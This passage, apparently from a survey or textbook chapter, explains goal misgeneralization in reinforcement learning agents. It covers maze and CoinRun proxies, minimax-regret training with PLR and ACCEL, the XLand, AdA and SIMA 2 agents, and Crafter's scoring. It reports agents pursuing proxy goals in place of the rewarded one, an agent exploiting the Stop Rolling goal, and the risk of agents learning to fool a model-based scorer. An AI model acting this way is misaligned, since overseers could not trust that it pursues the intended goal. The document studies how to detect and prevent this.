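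Brown and Young built a model to predict what agents will pursue, at least in their own mazes. It gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training on one target raises the values of its features, some faster than others. With 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, it predicted the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When fitted only to agents trained on one target, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two targets in turn. The model has so far covered only one network design and one kind of maze, but it addresses the question the theorem leaves open, namely which of several equally successful goals an agent will acquire.

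### The odds of meeting a rare level in a test

The share $\alpha$ also limits what a test can reveal. If an experimenter draws $n$ random levels from the training generator, the probability that at least one is distinguishing is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $n = 500$, the chance of sampling at least one revealing level is about 39%. So in roughly six tests out of ten, the experimenter would see only levels in which perfectly pursuing the proxy also earns the best possible return.

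| Share of distinguishing levels | Chance that 500 levels include one | Levels needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 39% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | about 300,000 |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

Even if the test includes a revealing level, the average return barely changes. One complete failure in 500 levels lowers it by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent also fails one level in ten for ordinary reasons, such as running out of time, the average has a standard error of about 0.013, more than six times the effect of the revealing level.

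Drawing more levels makes the test more likely to include a distinguishing one, but the expected drop in the average is still at most $\alpha$. For a drop of 0.001, the experimenter would need about 360,000 levels to reduce the standard error to half the drop, and the average still wouldn't show what caused it. Watching recordings of the failures would be more useful, although in a test of 500 levels the revealing failure would be one of about fifty.

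If the generator never produces a distinguishing level, as in ordinary CoinRun, the probability is zero for every $n$.

Revealing levels may become rarer as environments become more complex. Jiang notes that as the space of possible environments grows, random sampling can become combinatorially less likely to produce the ones useful for learning. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of random mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most of them, the agent can walk straight to the goal and treat the door as another wall. The agent has to fetch the key to get past the door in only a very small fraction of the mazes.

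### Training against the worst levels

An average gives a rare level little weight, however badly the agent does in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore study a different training objective, minimax expected regret. For each policy, an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy's expected regret is highest. Training looks for the policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

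$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\text{Regret}_R(\pi,\Lambda).$$

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed this objective for reinforcement learning. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm keeps adjusting the training levels to suit the agent's current abilities. Researchers introduced this method mainly to make agents learn faster and play more robustly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether it also affects which goal an agent learns.

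Their second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. A single policy can then play optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore has expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

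In the numerical example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the proxy policy's regret can exceed 0.9, more than 45 times the threshold of 0.02. Training therefore couldn't stop at the proxy policy. The theorem also doesn't require knowing what the proxy is. It covers every proxy that, when pursued, lowers return in some of the levels available to the adversary.

The adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the agent's return because minimising return could favour impossible levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in levels the agent finds easy and in unsolvable ones, where even the best policy fails, and highest in difficult but solvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised return. In one of their games, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it selected were unsolvable,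 compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents played badly even in ordinary levels.

The theorem assumes that the adversary always finds the worst distribution. If the adversary can fall short by $\delta$, the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the minimax optimum, which no current method can ensure.

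The adversary can also keep selecting levels in which hidden information prevents the agent from improving. For example, if a mouse has to choose between two corridors without seeing which one leads to the cheese, any policy will sometimes choose wrongly, so it will have some regret compared with a policy that knew the answer. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that learning then stagnates, although the agent could still improve in other levels. They propose a refined objective, and an algorithm for it that continues learning. Without such a refinement, the adversary could neglect distinguishing levels if the agent's regret in them is lower than the regret it can't avoid elsewhere.

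### Three games with an adjustable share

To test real training methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of the games that Langosco and colleagues had adapted from Procgen. Each level is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the agent sees the whole grid.

| Game | What earns reward | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
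| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The division into two kinds of level is approximate. Some randomly placed cheese is unreachable, for example, and in Keys and Chests the layout determines how much an agent loses by collecting extra keys. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers also made the proxy easier to learn by showing the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese's position in only one.

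The agents trained on mixtures in which the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Every agent was then tested on levels from the generator of distinguishing levels. All the agents learned with PPO, but their training levels came from three methods.

Domain randomization, the standard approach, draws a new batch of levels from the mixture in each round and trains the agent on them. It aims for the highest average return.

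Prioritized level replay (PLR) is the method Jiang tested on Procgen. The robust version used here keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each without training on it, and stores those with the highest estimates. In other rounds it trains the agent on levels from the store. It can therefore repeat a distinguishing level many times, but only after the generator has produced one.

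ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same and also makes altered copies. After each training round, it applies 12 random edits to the levels just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It then keeps the copies with the highest estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. ACCEL could therefore make more versions of the distinguishing levels it had found, but couldn't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

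Both replay methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two. The max-latest estimator subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The oracle-latest estimator replaces the agent's highest return with the true maximum. In the cheese games, this maximum is $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of steps in the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the program finds it by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Few realistic tasks allow such a calculation, so the oracle results show how well the methods could work with better estimates.

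### How common the revealing levels had to be

With domain randomization, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this.

By the published settings, a run of 200 million steps in Cheese in the Corner should include about 1.6 million levels. At 1%, about 16,000 of them would be distinguishing, yet agents trained with domain randomization still ignored the cheese. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failures, so no single percentage is safe for every game.

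The replay methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that pursued the cheese when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every share above zero. At the lowest of these shares, 0.001%, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in an entire run of either cheese game. PLR with the max-latest estimator was the weakest replay method overall.

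The low scores came from agents pursuing the proxy. In the two cheese games, every agent earned a high return in ordinary levels, so its basic skills were intact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how often agents in distinguishing levels reached the corner or the dish, although reaching either had never earned a reward by itself. This proxy return rose as the true return fell. In Keys and Chests, they measured hoarding by counting the keys an agent was carrying.

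In further experiments, when the dish, like the cheese, appeared in only one input channel, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares of revealing levels. Adding channels for the dish made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue it, but hardly affected those trained with the replay methods. The threshold therefore depends on how often the proxy fails and on how noticeable it is, a factor the first theorem leaves out.

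Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and so reduce $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, domain randomization was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the replay methods were after 200 million. This comparison matters because the replay methods play extra episodes to estimate regret and took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps.

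An agent with a good average could still fail in some cases. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one agent from each training condition in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different places. Agents from the stronger methods reached the cheese in more of these places, but some still failed to reach it in others.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had none to repeat or copy. Another version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese or change the balance of keys and chests, filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even at $\alpha = 0$. For this to work, the designer doesn't have to guess the proxy but does have to let the relevant feature vary. An editor for CoinRun that could only add platforms and enemies would never produce a level showing that the agent ignores the coin.

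The same kind of search could test a finished agent by keeping the policy fixed and editing levels to increase the agent's regret. This should find a revealing level much faster than random sampling. It would also find levels that are simply too hard for the agent, so the experimenter would still have to check what the agent did in each one.

### Misleading regret estimates in Keys and Chests

ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, and its adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the problem to the estimator, which counts a high return as possible only if the agent has already achieved it.

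An ordinary level has ten chests, so an agent carrying a key is likely to reach one by chance. A distinguishing level has only three, so an agent that keeps collecting keys may never open them all. Suppose the agent opens one chest on average in the distinguishing level and has never opened more. The estimated regret is zero, although opening all three could earn about two more points. If the agent averages two chests in an ordinary level but once opened three, the estimated regret there is one. The adversary therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the distinguishing level, which would have corrected the agent.

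This harmed ACCEL more than PLR. The researchers suggest this is because ACCEL is more flexible, so it could follow the misleading estimates further.

More computation can give better estimates. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, which trains a separate policy with PPO to find the best return for each level it evaluates. This takes a lot of computation when each policy needs many steps to learn.

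Mead and colleagues propose maximised negative advantage, an estimate that takes less computation. Roughly, a level scores highly if the critic predicted a high future return at some point in the episode but the agent then did worse than predicted. Any level the agent has never solved scores zero, so that impossible levels aren't favoured. In the mazes with keys and locked doors, PLR performed extremely poorly with two older estimates, including one similar to max-latest. With the new estimate, it was the best of the existing methods they compared. Their own level generator did better, but training with it took about four times as long.

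Mead and colleagues measured whether agents could solve difficult mazes, not whether they pursued the wrong goal. There is some reason to expect the new estimate to help with that too. In CoinRun, the critic predicted a high return when the agent neared the end wall, even if the coin was elsewhere. An agent that reached the wall and received nothing would therefore fall short of the prediction, which should give the level a high score. But if the agent had never collected the coin in that level, the score would be reset to zero, and the adversary would discard a level that could reveal the wrong goal. No one has yet tested which effect is stronger.

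### Access to the right levels and the right reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume agents can train in distinguishing levels once the method has found them. This assumption is reasonable for a simulator with adjustable settings, but less so if the revealing situations occur only after deployment. For that case, they suggest other approaches, such as having the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help. The second theorem's guarantee also applies only to the levels the adversary can choose from. If every maze contains yellow cheese, the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does when the cheese is white.

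They also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure in the maze games, because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In a more complicated task, designers may have written the reward function with ordinary cases in mind. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the player for reaching the right-hand wall, assuming the coin would always be there. In ordinary levels, the player would get the same reward as for reaching the coin. If the coin were moved, though, an agent that turned back for it would have high regret, and minimax training would teach the agent to run past the coin more reliably.

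## XLand: unseen games with the goal stated to the agent

In the mazes and platform games, the agent had to learn from experience what earned reward, because its input didn't identify the coin or the cheese as the goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at the AI laboratory DeepMind used their environment XLand, which generates both 3D worlds and the games that agents play in them. What earns reward changes from game to game, and the agent receives a description of its current goal at every step, but never the reward itself.

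### Worlds, games and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The generator makes a world by fitting together floor tiles and ramps, keeping the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area, and placing players and movable objects on it. The objects are black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting point. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

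Each player has a goal made of predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any moment. There are 212 predicates, built from four relations (near, on, see and hold) between objects, players and coloured floors. A goal has one or more options, each of which is a list of predicates, or their negations, that must all be true at once. The player earns 1 point for every step on which at least one option is satisfied, and 0 otherwise.

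One of the paper's examples is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Let $h$ be 1 if the agent holds a purple sphere, $n$ if it is near a yellow sphere, $s$ if it sees the opponent, and $e$ if the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere. Each is 0 otherwise. The goal and its reward are

$$g = (h \wedge n) \vee (n \wedge s \wedge e), \qquad r_g = \max\{\min(h, n),\ \min(n, s, e)\}.$$

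The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if either option is.

| Situation | $h$ | $n$ | $s$ | $e$ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent beside the yellow sphere, empty-handed opponent in view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent picks up the yellow sphere but stays close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent picks up a purple sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

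An agent that satisfies this goal from step 201 until the end earns 700 of the 900 points, leaving discounting aside.

The agent receives a small colour image from its own viewpoint, readings about its movement and anything it is holding, its last action, and its goal coded as grids of numbers. It doesn't see the other players' goals. During training, the critic also received the previous reward, but the actor did not. At test time, the agent therefore has to judge from its observations whether it has met its goal.

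### What stating the goal changes

In XLand, the goal description varies between games, and the reward varies with it. In the same world, the agent might have to stand near a purple sphere in one game and hold a yellow cube in another. A policy that always went to the purple sphere would do badly in the second game. The agent in one of the paper's illustrations had trained on 700,000 games, so always pursuing the same object would have lost it a great deal of reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, adding the same caption, "touch the coin", to every level would have made no difference, because a policy that ignored it and went right would have earned just as much.

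Stating the goal to the agent removes the kind of proxy that misled the agents in CoinRun and the mazes, but the description itself can become a proxy. XLand calculates the reward from the same goal it gives the agent, so following the description earns the reward in every task, in both training and testing. Procgen's Plunder had a similar feature, a sign that always showed the correct colour of ship to shoot. If an experimenter described one goal and rewarded another, the XLand agent would presumably follow the description, because it has no way to detect that it earned no reward.

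High scores in XLand can show that an agent's behaviour tracks the reward when the reward and its description change together, but not what the agent would do if the description were wrong. The designers of an agent meant to take instructions may want it to follow the description, but then a badly written goal will make it pursue the wrong thing.

### What the test tasks hold out

The main test set has 1,678 world-game pairs. The agent plays each pair with seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player stands still, one acts at random, and the others are agents trained earlier in the project. The test goals have up to three options with up to three predicates each. Stooke and colleagues removed goals that every state would satisfy and goals that no state would satisfy.

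The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. The skills these tasks require are easier to identify, and the training generator would produce many of the tasks very rarely or never.

The researchers rejected any training game that matched a test game exactly or after its objects were consistently recoloured. Suppose a test game requires one player to hold a purple sphere and the other to be near a yellow pyramid. Training could not include the same game with a black sphere, but it could include one with a yellow cube in place of the pyramid. The researchers also rejected training worlds that matched test worlds. In the main text they describe holding out games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set, but in the appendix they describe only rejecting matches.

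A game is a set of goals, one for each player, so an unseen game can still give the agent a familiar goal. Hide and seek was not a training game, for example, but Stooke and colleagues point out that agents did train on games in which their own goal was to see the other player, and only the other player's goal was different. Training and test games also use the same predicates. The main test therefore measures how well agents handle new combinations of familiar parts. Kirk and colleagues give the example of combining low friction with low gravity when the agent has met each only separately.

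The researchers also kept a separate validation set of 2,900 pairs out of the training tasks, but they used it to select agents. They trained several agents at once and regularly replaced weaker ones with altered copies of those that scored better on validation tasks. The scores below come from the test set, which was not used in this selection.

### How an agent can score 112%

Returns in XLand are hard to compare because some goals take much longer to reach than others, and some can be met only briefly. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the agent's return in each game by a reference value:

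$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's return}}{\text{reference return}}.$$

For each game, the researchers average the agent's return over worlds, against the mixture of opponents that is hardest for it. They divide this average by a reference, the best return that a mixture of known agents achieves under the same conditions, to get a normalised score. They rank the games from the agent's lowest normalised score to its highest. A score of 82% at the 10th percentile means that the agent reached at least 82% of the reference in about nine games out of ten.

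The reference for the test set comes from a fixed pool of earlier agents, so a better agent can score above 100%. If the pool's best return in a game is 300 and the new agent earns 336, its score is 112%, even if a perfect player could earn 800.

The researchers trained five generations of agents, and each after the first began by imitating the best agent from the one before. In the first two generations, an agent earned a point each time it met its goal and each time it then undid it, which encouraged it to explore by moving things around. Later generations trained on the ordinary reward.

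| Agent | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the second generation | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent, fifth generation | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation is the share of tasks in which the agent earns reward on at least one of the 900 steps. It is nearly the same for the two agents in the table, although the first had trained to switch its goal on and off and the second to keep it satisfied. Even an agent that never moves would participate in one of the hand-written tasks, Stay Where You Spawn, which rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

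Stooke and colleagues examined the remaining 5% of test tasks and concluded that even a human couldn't solve them. Most required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The final agent participates in all the other tasks. Stooke and colleagues judged these tasks unsolvable after seeing that the agent failed them, but the judgment seems reasonable where the opponent has no reason to cooperate.

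The final agent did less well on the hand-written tasks, and never earned any reward in six of the 42. In one of these, Make Follow Easy, it has to lead another player to a certain floor, and the other player's policy is to follow it. The agent learned to do this after 30 minutes of extra training, so the task is solvable.

Across all 42 tasks, the final agent's average return was 585, or 65% of the 900 points it would earn by meeting the goal on every step. Stooke and colleagues also fine-tuned the agent on some of these tasks by training it further on each one. Before fine-tuning, its return on them was only 39% of 900, presumably because they picked tasks with room for improvement. After 100 million steps of fine-tuning on each task, it reached 77%, compared with 9% for an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps.

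These percentages understate how close the agent comes to the best possible play, because even a perfect player usually needs time to reach the objects in its goal, and an opponent may hold it back in a competitive game. A return of 351 (39% of 900) could therefore be poor in one task and nearly perfect in another. The 77% is not a zero-shot result.

### Changing the goal halfway through

The most direct evidence about what the agent pursues comes from an experiment that changed its goal during an episode. In training, the goal had stayed the same throughout each episode. Stooke and colleagues took 500 test tasks in which the goal was a single predicate and the co-players stood still. They extended each episode to 1,350 steps, changed the goal after the first 450, and scored only the remaining 900. For comparison, they also ran the same agent with its memory erased when the goal changed.

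The two scores were almost identical. An agent that kept heading for its first target would usually have scored much worse, so its behaviour evidently followed the new description. This is better evidence of pursuit than a high score on ordinary test levels, because the agent changed course when the experimenters changed what earned reward.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the network's design partly explains how easily the agent switches goals. Its memory processes the images and other readings but never receives the goal, which enters afterwards in a module that has no memory of its own. To keep pursuing an old goal, the agent would need some record of it, and the network has no direct way to keep one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about this agent, but it doesn't show that other agents trained on many stated goals would switch as readily.

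The scores could also be equal because two opposite effects cancelled out. The agent that kept its memory had spent 450 steps in the world before scoring began, so it should have known better where things were. It could have gained from that and lost about as much by being slow to change course. Recording where each agent went just after the switch would settle this. The test also used only the simplest goals, and the agent had no competitors.

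One recorded episode shows a similar change of course with a more complicated goal. The agent has three options and at first prepares to take a black pyramid to an orange floor. After about 2.5 seconds it sees a yellow sphere, which makes another option possible, and it takes the pyramid to the sphere instead. The network's prediction for that option rises sharply when the sphere appears. This is a single chosen example, but a fixed route or a preference for one floor would not easily explain it.

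### Recognising success without seeing the reward

The agent never sees its reward, so it can stop at the right moment only if it recognises that it has met its goal. In one puzzle, it must put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first brings all the cubes together, then keeps rearranging them. At around 50 seconds it comes upon an arrangement that works, looks at it and stops moving the cubes.

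Trial and error of this kind is a clumsy strategy, but it could solve many games. It still tracks what is rewarded rather than being aimless, because the agent stops moving things around only when the arrangement fits the stated goal.

Stooke and colleagues also looked for signs of this recognition inside the network. They recorded its internal activity in 180,000 moments of play and arranged the records on a two-dimensional map, with similar patterns close together. They could tell from a moment's position on the map whether the agent was earning reward, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on rewarded and unrewarded moments) of at least 80%.

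The same picture can be a success under one goal and a failure under another, so the network must combine what it sees with its stated goal. This goes further than the coin detector in CoinRun, which found the same object in every level. However, the training method encouraged this, because two extra tasks trained the network to predict whether the predicates in its goal were true and to match the predictions of the critic that did see the reward. The researchers also didn't alter these internal signals to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. The analysis shows that the network contains the information, and the cube puzzle suggests that the agent uses it.

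The map showed no sign that the network tracked every predicate in a goal with several options. Stooke and colleagues infer that the network attends mainly to the option it is following.

### Worlds without traps

The agent's failures show what it learned from regularities in its worlds. In some hand-written tasks, the agent has to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object on the far side. It fell into the chasm, which has no way out.

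No training world contained a place like this. An agent that fell off a ledge could always find its way back, so a fall only delayed it. Stooke and colleagues say the failures suggest that agents assume they can't get trapped. A policy of heading for the object without trying to avoid falls would have worked well throughout training.

The fall is consistent with an agent that was trying to reach the right object but had learned something false about the terrain, so it doesn't show that the agent had the wrong target. This makes it closer to a capability failure than to the case of the mouse that preferred the corner. The agent's steering and vision didn't break down, but it had never needed to tell a harmless drop from a permanent one, and ordinary test worlds wouldn't have exposed this. The size of the gap also mattered, since the agent earned some reward in the task with a smaller gap and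 none in the one with a larger gap.

Another regularity led to more mixed results. In training worlds, the agent could always walk to the higher floors. Stooke and colleagues put a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp and told the agent to get near it. The agent looked around, then began throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed against the upper floor, and the agent froze it in place and walked up it to the pyramid. The researchers acknowledge that the throwing may have been a search for a ramp or just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. The agent's quick use of the slab once it happened to land there is more telling. However, the agent failed in hand-written tasks that required several ramps.

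### The rolling ball

In Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns reward on every step when the sphere isn't touching the floor at the bottom and the agent isn't holding it. The final agent of the fourth generation repeatedly picked the sphere up and dropped it, earning reward while it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere back up the slope and blocked it with its body. It often pinned the sphere against the wall and then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

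Dropping the ball satisfies the stated goal exactly, because the formula doesn't mention rolling. The agent was pursuing the reward, but not very well. At 7.5 steps per second, a fall lasting half a second earns about 4 points, while a sphere pinned early in the episode could earn several hundred. The designers also intended the ball to be blocked, so the more skilled agent did what they had in mind. If dropping the ball had earned more than blocking it, greater skill would have made the behaviour worse from the designers' point of view. Both agents count as participants, so that measure doesn't distinguish between them.

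Even an accurately stated goal can leave the agent more than one way to earn reward. In another experiment, the agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while its opponent wanted the yellow one on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. As training went on, agents increasingly chose the purple sphere, which avoided conflict with the opponent but did not necessarily raise their return in this game. Brown and Young's maze agents also had consistent preferences among equally rewarded options. We can't predict such preferences from the stated goal, and the average return may hardly reflect them.

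Stooke and colleagues also describe habits that depend only loosely on the goal. The agent tends to tag any player who is holding an object that its goal mentions, whatever that player intends to do with it. This is usually sensible in a competitive game, but it could be a mistake if the other player were carrying the object to where the agent needed it. A game like that would test whether the agent drops the habit when it conflicts with the goal.

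### AdA: learning from reward during the test

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind trained in a later version of the environment, XLand 2.0. This version adds production rules, which replace some objects with others. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube and a new black cube. Some combinations of objects lead to dead ends. The experimenter can hide all or part of a rule from the agent, so AdA knows its goal but may have to discover how the world works before it can reach that goal.

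AdA plays the same task several times in a row. Each attempt, called a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and then the task resets. The agent keeps its memory between trials and loses it only when the series ends. In training, a series had up to six trials. The network's weights don't change during the test, so everything AdA learns about a new task has to be in its memory.

Unlike the first XLand agent, AdA receives the previous step's reward as an input, along with its goal and any visible parts of the rules. If a combination of objects earned nothing in the first trial, AdA can try another in the second. The paper reports that AdA adapts to difficult unseen tasks about as quickly as trained human players.

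Whether these results count as zero-shot depends on the definition. AdA's weights are fixed, so it gets no further training in the usual sense. But a score from the sixth trial also reflects what AdA learned in the previous five, partly from the reward, so it measures something different from a first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* calls this few-shot adaptation and contrasts it with zero-shot generalisation. AdA never met the test tasks in training, and some tests also use an unfamiliar number of trials.

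Because AdA receives its reward as an input, an experimenter could describe one goal and reward another over several trials, then see whether AdA shifted towards what earned reward. This experiment couldn't work with the first agent. The result isn't obvious in advance, because the described goal and the reward always agree in ordinary training. An agent that observes its reward also won't necessarily use it to correct its course. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, for example, observed its penalties and still followed the misleading bot.

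### SIMA 2: instructions in ordinary language

The goals in both versions of XLand are written in a small artificial language. SIMA 2, a later Google DeepMind agent, takes instructions in everyday language and images. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the agent as a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, trained further on commercial video games and research environments. It watches the screen and controls the game through the keyboard and mouse. Most of its gameplay data are recordings of people following instructions, so it learned largely by imitation, and its behaviour is weaker evidence of what reward alone teaches an agent.

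The word "unseen" covers several kinds of test here. Within the training games, SIMA 2 starts from saved positions that are not in its training data, but the maps, menus and items are often the same, so this is a fairly weak test. A stronger test uses games that are missing from its gameplay training. The team measured its performance in two of them, ASKA (a Viking survival game) and Minecraft (50 tasks). They also tried it in The Gunk, an adventure game, and in photorealistic worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes from a text description or an opening image, but they judged these two by observation and not by a score.

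Some of these environments are newer to the agent than others. The web has a lot of material about Minecraft, and *SIMA 2* treats the game partly as a test of how well the agent can use what Gemini learned about it in training. ASKA has been publicly available only since June 2024, so Gemini's training data probably contains less about it. A newly generated Genie 3 scene can't have been in the training data, although its streets and landscapes may resemble many that were.

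| Agent | How it receives its goal | Is reward an input? | What is new in the test | Learning during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First XLand agent | Coded predicates | No | Games and worlds, plus hand-written tasks | Memory within one episode |
| AdA | Coded predicates | Yes | Tasks and, in some tests, the number of trials | Memory across several trials |
| SIMA 2 | Language and images | No | Saved positions, whole games and generated scenes | Its history of recent frames and messages |

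SIMA 2 can also improve in an environment that is new to it. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. Its performance after this training isn't zero-shot, even in a world that no person has ever seen, because the agent has trained there.

This process also removes the exact match between goal and reward that XLand guarantees. XLand checks the simulation directly to determine whether the agent is holding a purple sphere. A model that scores attempts has to estimate whether the agent followed the instruction, and it can be wrong. If it scored attempts highly when they only looked successful, the agent could learn to produce those instead, and the reward would favour different behaviour from the instruction. An independent check of what happened in the world would reveal this, but a rising score from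 the same model wouldn't.

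## Crafter and Craftax: achievements in random worlds

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of the video game Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new world, but the rewarded achievements never change. Unlike the first XLand agent, which received a stated goal in every game, an agent in Crafter receives no input that names these achievements.

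Each world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares with grassland, forests, lakes and mountains. The agent's only input is a small colour picture that shows the nearest 9 by 7 squares and its health, supplies and tools. It has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies and skeletons while it collects materials and makes tools, and it chooses among 17 actions. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

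Crafter has 22 achievements, including drinking water, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. Many depend on others. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the agent can mine only after making a wood pickaxe at a table.

An achievement earns 1 point only the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. The reward also falls by 0.1 for each health point the agent loses and rises by 0.1 for each one it recovers. The agent can have at most 9 health points, so these changes lower the return by at most 0.9, and rounding the return up gives the number of achievements unlocked.

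### Return and score

Researchers usually compare Crafter agents by a score instead of by return. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement $i$, and $N = 22$, the score is

$$S = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1.$$

This is a geometric mean of the success rates, with 1 added to each rate and subtracted again at the end so that one achievement the agent never unlocks doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. The effect of an improvement on the score depends on the ratio of the new $1 + s_i$ to the old one. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% doubles $1 + s_i$, and so does raising it from 49% to 99%. Both improvements raise the score equally, but the first adds 0.01 to the average return and the second adds 0.50.

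The two measures can therefore rank agents differently. This can happen, for example, in a game with only two achievements, collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, if we ignore health.

| Agent | Collects wood | Makes a stone pickaxe | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 0.90 | $\sqrt{91 \times 1} - 1 = 8.5\%$ |
| B | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | $\sqrt{41 \times 11} - 1 = 20.2\%$ |

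Agent A earns more reward, but agent B's score is more than twice as high. Hafner wanted a measure that favours broad exploration, and acknowledges that it judges agents on something they optimise only indirectly. An agent of limited capacity may earn the most reward by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones. An agent can therefore pursue the reward faithfully and still get a low Crafter score, so judging pursuit also requires looking at the return and the 22 separate success rates.

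### A new world in every episode

Procgen has separate training and test levels, but Crafter's standard protocol has no held-out set. The agent gets 1 million steps, and its success rates cover every episode in those steps, including the first ones. A held-out set isn't needed because each episode takes place in a world the agent hasn't seen before. The same was true for the CoinRun agent that got a new level in every episode.

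Crafter's worlds are randomly generated, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a map. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) scored agents both in training and in a separate evaluation. In the ordinary game, the two scores differed by at most 0.2 percentage points for each of six types of agent.

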